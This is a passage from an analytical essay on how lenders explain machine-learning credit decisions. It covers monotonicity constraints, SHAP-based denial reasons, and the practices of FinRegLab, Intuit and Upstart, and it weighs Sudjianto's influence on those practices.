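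These examples support Sudjianto's argument, but they come from a company with a product to sell, and they do not show how common such reasons are. McBurnett and colleagues report that 99.79 percent of the unconstrained network's reasons for the car loans differed from NeuroDecision's, but that figure includes any change in content or order, even harmless ones. The researchers also promise too much when they write that a consumer who acts on the reasons from a properly built model will always improve her score. Monotonicity guarantees only that her estimated risk will not rise if one input improves and the others stay the same. If she lowers her utilization by opening another card, other inputs change too, because she adds an inquiry and a new account.

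The most independent test of explanation tools comes from Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a project by the nonprofit FinRegLab with researchers at Stanford. They tested open-source tools and tools from seven companies, including Zest AI and H2O.ai. Each company explained the same four models: a logistic regression, a simple neural network, an XGBoost model, and a complex network that used hundreds of credit-report inputs. Four companies also supplied their own models, one of which was a monotone XGBoost. The data were real credit records from 2009 to 2017. The tests measured fidelity (whether a tool identifies inputs that relate to the model's decision), consistency between tools, and usefulness for tasks such as helping applicants gain approval.

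Blattner and colleagues found that some tools identified relevant information about the models, though none was best at every task. Zest AI quotes their finding that the high-fidelity tools for denial reasons all used a version of SHAP. It also reports that LIME did poorly and that the best tool did as well on complex models as on simple ones. These results are good evidence that post-hoc explanations of opaque models can be reliable. They are weaker evidence about the value of expert constraints, because the data provider had hidden some input names, which limited how much the companies could use their knowledge of credit.

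Whether an explanation gets a high fidelity score also depends on the test. Shanklin and colleagues show that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure removes the named inputs and checks how much of the support for the decision disappears, while another keeps only those inputs and checks how much remains. When either of two bad factors can trigger a penalty, as in the earlier example, an explanation that names only one of them scores well on the second measure but badly on the first.

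In its own test, Zest AI replaces the inputs behind a stated reason with values from approved borrowers and rescores the applicant. For eight reasons from one of its models, scores improved by 15 to 53 percent on average. But Zest AI does not report what happens when it replaces inputs that the letter did not name, so the test does not show that the stated reasons were the main ones.

### What a constraint can cost

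Zest AI's main objection is that choosing an interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy". A less accurate lender refuses people who would have repaid and lends to people who will not. Zest AI says that more accurate models have in many cases let its clients approve 40 percent more Black and Hispanic borrowers at the same level of risk, but that figure compares machine learning with older methods. The white paper gives no figures comparing constrained with unconstrained machine learning, and the results from Equifax and from Yang and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy can be very small.

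Monotonicity constraints sometimes make a model perform worse. Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, compared XGBoost with and without the constraints on loans from the online lender Lending Club. The constraints pushed everyone's estimated risk toward the average. Estimates fell more for people who went on to default than for people who repaid, which explains why the constrained model performed worse. The abstract doesn't include the size of the difference in performance. Alonso-Robisco and colleagues think the constraints would not, in principle, reduce access to credit, and they found that the ranking of important inputs changed little.

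A monotonicity constraint does the most harm when the expected direction is wrong for some applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov built such a case into their simulation. For most people, higher utilization raises risk. But if the oldest account is less than about 39 months old and there is no serious delinquency, risk at first falls as utilization rises. For the newest files, it falls by about 0.15 log-odds between zero and 40 percent utilization, then returns to its starting level by about 80 percent.

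A model that can never lower its risk estimate as utilization rises would have to treat risk as flat over this stretch. Suppose a newcomer to credit who has not used her card is compared with a reference applicant who uses 40 percent. Her unused card counts slightly against her in the simulated population, but the constrained model cannot take that into account. Her letter would still be accurate because it would describe the model the bank used, but her estimated risk would be wrong.

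A constraint on file age would do much more damage in this simulation. At 80 percent utilization, a very new file has log-odds about 2.1 lower than a long-established one, and a rule that older files are never riskier would erase that difference. Sudjianto and Burakov designed these reversals to test their method and do not claim that they occur in real lending. But a bank that adopts a constraint assumes there are no such reversals among its own applicants, which it could check by also fitting an unconstrained model.

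### The reference and the wording

Monotonicity limits the sign of a share but does not determine which share is largest. The interaction model above is monotone in both inputs, yet changing the reference applicant changed the leading reason.

A monotonicity constraint also doesn't determine the wording of the denial letter. A bank that groups card balance, credit limit and utilization could constrain all three in the expected directions and would still have to choose which one to name. An applicant who reads "balance" will probably pay down her debt, while one who reads "credit limit" may ask her other lender for a higher limit.

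## What lenders adopted, and how far Sudjianto influenced it

Most lenders that use machine learning constrain the model's structure before training it, then use an attribution method to find the reasons for each denial. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes this practice in detail. It grew out of discussions with Citibank, Fifth Third, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony, in a working group under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It therefore reflects the practices of large banks that build their own models. It uses words such as "most" and "some", rather than percentages, to describe how common each approach is.

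### Banks and nonbanks

Large banks and online nonbank lenders accounted for most of the adoption covered in FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). Both had the same duty to give applicants reasons for a denial, but federal guidance on model risk formally applied only to banks. Some nonbanks agreed by contract to similar checks because investors or partner banks asked for them. Smaller banks often bought models from vendors, some of which told them little about how the models worked.

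By 2023 many lenders had moved from LIME to Shapley methods to explain individual decisions. FinRegLab expected most lenders with machine-learning models to use post-hoc attribution to prepare denial letters, even if the models were interpretable. Neither lenders nor regulators had a consistent standard for judging the tools. By 2026 banks often chose the attribution method at the same time as the model type, and FinRegLab advised lenders not to take denial reasons from a second, simpler model built to imitate the real one.

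Banks still tend to use fewer inputs than nonbanks, some of which use thousands. Each input needs data checks for as long as the model is in use, and a model with very many inputs is more likely to fit noise.

### Setting the structure

Lenders limit the depth of trees, the number of layers in a neural network, or the number of inputs the network may combine in an intermediate step. Some set strict limits by policy, while others test how much each limit reduces accuracy. A lender may also require monotonicity in general but allow exceptions for strong, intuitive patterns.

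Utilization is a common candidate for an exception. According to FinRegLab, models often learn that people who barely use their credit are riskier than moderate users, so "credit usage too high" would be false for someone whose low usage raised her risk. The lender could force the curve to move in only one direction, but the model might then predict less well for light or heavy users. It could instead keep the curve and write separate reasons for high and low usage, or let another input capture the opposite effect. Sudjianto's case for monotonicity supports forcing the curve in one direction, although he and Burakov built such a reversal into their 2026 simulation.

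### Calculating and testing the reasons

The attribution method depends on the model. For XGBoost, lenders often use a version of SHAP that amounts to averaging Baseline Shapley over many reference applicants. For neural networks, they tend to use integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from the reference applicant's data to the declined applicant's and adds up each input's effect along the way. In the earlier example with an interaction, integrated gradients gives the same shares as Baseline Shapley. The two methods can differ on other models, and integrated gradients does not suit trees, whose outputs change in jumps. Some lenders have begun using Owen values, a Shapley method that divides the gap among groups of inputs and then within each group.

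Many lenders use approved applicants as the reference instead of the software's default, a random sample of the data used to build the model. Others use everyone who applied, or the highest score the model can give. A lender that uses the highest score does not have to change the reference when it moves its cutoff. FinRegLab treats this variety as acceptable and does not report how often the choice of reference changes the reasons given for a denial. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation suggests that it could change them often. If so, lenders with similar models are sending quite different letters.

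Most lenders that group inputs appear to calculate individual shares first and then add them up. FinRegLab gives this example:

| Reason | Shares of individual inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Too many recent card delinquencies | 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Credit utilization too high | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Unsecured balances too high | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Recent bankruptcies | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without grouping, all four reasons in the letter would concern delinquencies. FinRegLab says adding the values within each group is valid because Shapley values can be summed. The totals still account for the whole gap, but they can differ from the shares found by swapping whole groups.

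To test the delinquency reason, the lender replaces all four delinquency inputs with those of an applicant chosen at random from the best in the sample. It then checks whether the estimated risk falls and delinquency drops down the list of reasons. It repeats this for the other reasons and for many applicants. FinRegLab also suggests replacing the inputs behind reasons left out of the letter, to see whether changing any of them would have improved the score more.

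Zest AI's published test lacks that last step, which would catch the problem in Shanklin and colleagues' example, where the letter omits the factor whose correction would help most. The step would not help when either of two bad factors alone is enough to trigger a penalty.

### Intuit: constrain, then attribute

In *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring*, Wang, Lesner and colleagues (2020) give an early published example of a constrained model in use. They worked at Intuit, whose QuickBooks Capital business lends to small firms that use its accounting software. The loans averaged $19,000 and ran for six to twelve months. Each applicant supplied about six months of bank transactions.

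Wang and colleagues trained several models on three-quarters of the loan data and compared them on the rest using the K-S statistic. This is the largest gap, at any cutoff, between the share of bad loans and the share of good loans that a model would reject. A model that rejects 60 percent of bad loans and 20 percent of good ones at the cutoff where this gap is largest has a K-S of 0.40. Monotone XGBoost scored 0.437, which was 7 percent higher than a traditional scorecard's 0.410. A neural network scored 0.385.

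In a separate comparison, the constraints raised XGBoost's K-S by 8 percent on average. If the gain was similar on the test loans, XGBoost without constraints would have scored about 0.405, no better than the scorecard. Wang and colleagues suspect that the constraints kept the model from fitting noise. The data were noisy because the software that categorized the bank transactions was right only about 80 percent of the time. This result is better evidence for Sudjianto's view of accuracy than his team's simulation, because the loans were real. But it comes from one lender with unusually noisy data, and constraints made predictions worse on the Lending Club loans.

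Suppose a firm applies with a low average bank balance.

1. The constraint ensures that a higher balance never raises the firm's estimated risk if its other inputs stay the same.
2. SHAP gives each input a share of the firm's score, and the balance receives the largest.
3. A table links every input to one reason code and records whether high values raise or lower risk.
4. The code supplies a sentence such as "Your average bank balance is too low", which is the wording Wang and colleagues give for their scorecard.

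Missing data can undermine the monotonicity constraint. For one input, 85 percent of loans had a value at or near zero, and 7 percent of those loans went bad. Among the rest, the rate fell from 62 percent just above zero to 17 percent at the highest values. If zero also stands for "no information", the model can learn the wrong direction for everyone who supplied a figure, and the denial letter will be wrong too. Wang and colleagues recommend a separate yes-or-no input that records whether the value is missing.

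They also compared the XGBoost model's reasons with the scorecard's. The reasons matched for about 52 percent of the riskiest tenth of loans and 42 percent of the least risky tenth. Wang and colleagues call this reasonable and suspect that the reasons differ when no single one dominates. But both models were monotone and used the same lender's data, so the reason in a firm's letter could depend heavily on which of two defensible models Intuit used.

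QuickBooks Capital has used the XGBoost model since July 2019. The 20 percent cut in its default rate was a forecast, because many of the loans had not yet matured.

### Upstart: attribute, then check the wording

Upstart lets its models learn more complicated relationships and does more work on the explanation. Suppose it declines someone whose credit file shows many recent inquiries. Its model has several inputs about these, including the number of inquiries in the past six months and the number of days in the past 30 with an inquiry. Upstart adds up their SHAP values to form a component called something like "Recent Inquiries". If that component is among the main causes of the denial, the draft reason is "There is a high number of recent inquiries reported in your credit report."

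A direction score then measures whether the applicant's figures fit the phrase "high number", and the system can choose a different sentence if they do not. If the inquiry data are missing and their absence counted against the applicant, the letter instead cites a lack of information about recent inquiries. Upstart also planned, by the end of 2024, to group inputs by the meaning of their descriptions and to have a language model draft the sentences for a person to revise.

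The direction score only compares the sentence with the applicant's data, so it is weaker than a monotonicity constraint's guarantee about the model. On the earlier utilization curve that dips at the top, "utilization too high" would fit the card applicant's figures and presumably pass the check, even though paying down some of her debt would raise her estimated risk. Upstart gives neither a formula for the score nor an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

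### Deciding what the applicant reads

Lenders disagree about how much detail helps. In FinRegLab's example, the reason "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" lets an applicant who never missed a mortgage payment spot an error. But it might lead others to pay their mortgage first and neglect debts that matter just as much to the score, so some lenders write "recent delinquencies on credit accounts" instead. Some replace "high credit utilization" with "You are using too much of your available credit." Few appear to test their wording on customers.

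A lender with two models must also decide which one to explain. Some banks use machine learning only for a second look at people their traditional model has declined. Many of these banks take the reasons from the traditional model, because it made the negative decision. Others explain the second model, since passing it would have led to approval.

### What bank validators ask

Banks also have reason to prefer simpler models because staff who did not build a model must approve it. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the guidance behind this review in 2011 (the Federal Reserve's version is SR 11-7), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. In April 2026, FinRegLab still described the guidance as the foundation of bank practice, though it does not expressly address machine learning. Federal officials had indicated in March that guidance on artificial intelligence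 might follow.

Under the guidance, a model should be conceptually sound, meaning that its design and the judgments behind it are "well informed, carefully considered, and consistent with published research". Validators rebuild the model from its data, check whether the relationships it learned make economic sense, and often compare it with a simpler one. Developers generally propose the more complex model only if it predicts better, but banks differ on how large the improvement must be. A few banks also validate the attribution tool as if it were a model.

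Sudjianto's claim that opaque models are harder to defend fits this procedure, since a developer who wants more complexity has to justify it. But the guidance also accepts some uncertainty in every model, as FinRegLab notes, and suggests responses such as conservative assumptions or a supplementary model. In 2023 some of the people FinRegLab consulted believed a sound model needs a justification for every input and relationship, which attribution tools cannot supply for the most complex models. Others were satisfied with the combined results of several tools.

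Banks also have a reason to set constraints early, because they usually prepare the denial reasons after choosing and approving a model. If they then find a curve that runs the wrong way, changing the model can mean validating it again.

### Sudjianto's part in this

By 2023, Sudjianto's work was recognized in the policy debate. FinRegLab cites his paper with Zhang for the argument that post-hoc explanations can make transparency requirements harder to meet. It cites his earlier work on ReLU networks to support the view that readable models can predict as well as complex ones. It cites others for the same views, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and FICO's Scott Zoldi, both for work published in 2019. It also cites the statistician David Hand, who argued in 2006 that sophisticated classifiers add little to simple ones.

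Monotonicity in credit models predates Sudjianto's papers on it. Wang and colleagues treat it as an existing requirement for scorecards and cite a 2016 record of the XGBoost feature that enforces it. Intuit began using its constrained model two years before Sudjianto and Zhang published their template and three years before the paper with Nair. The text of the Intuit paper does not cite Sudjianto. Equifax developed its own monotone neural network.

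The 2026 framework describes several practices Sudjianto has recommended, including monotonicity constraints, approved reference applicants and the grouping of related inputs. Its bibliography lists none of his work, and Wells Fargo was not among the four banks. That is weak evidence against his influence, because a bank's internal standards can spread through staff and examiners without citations. His papers with Nair and with Zhang do not resolve whether he influenced lenders, because neither documents how Wells Fargo decided real applications.

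None of these records shows that a lender adopted a method because of Sudjianto's arguments. They support the more modest claim that he systematized preferences lenders and score developers already held. Lenders may also have influenced him. His 2026 paper applies Baseline Shapley to gradient-boosted trees with approved applicants as the reference, and many lenders were already using a similar combination.
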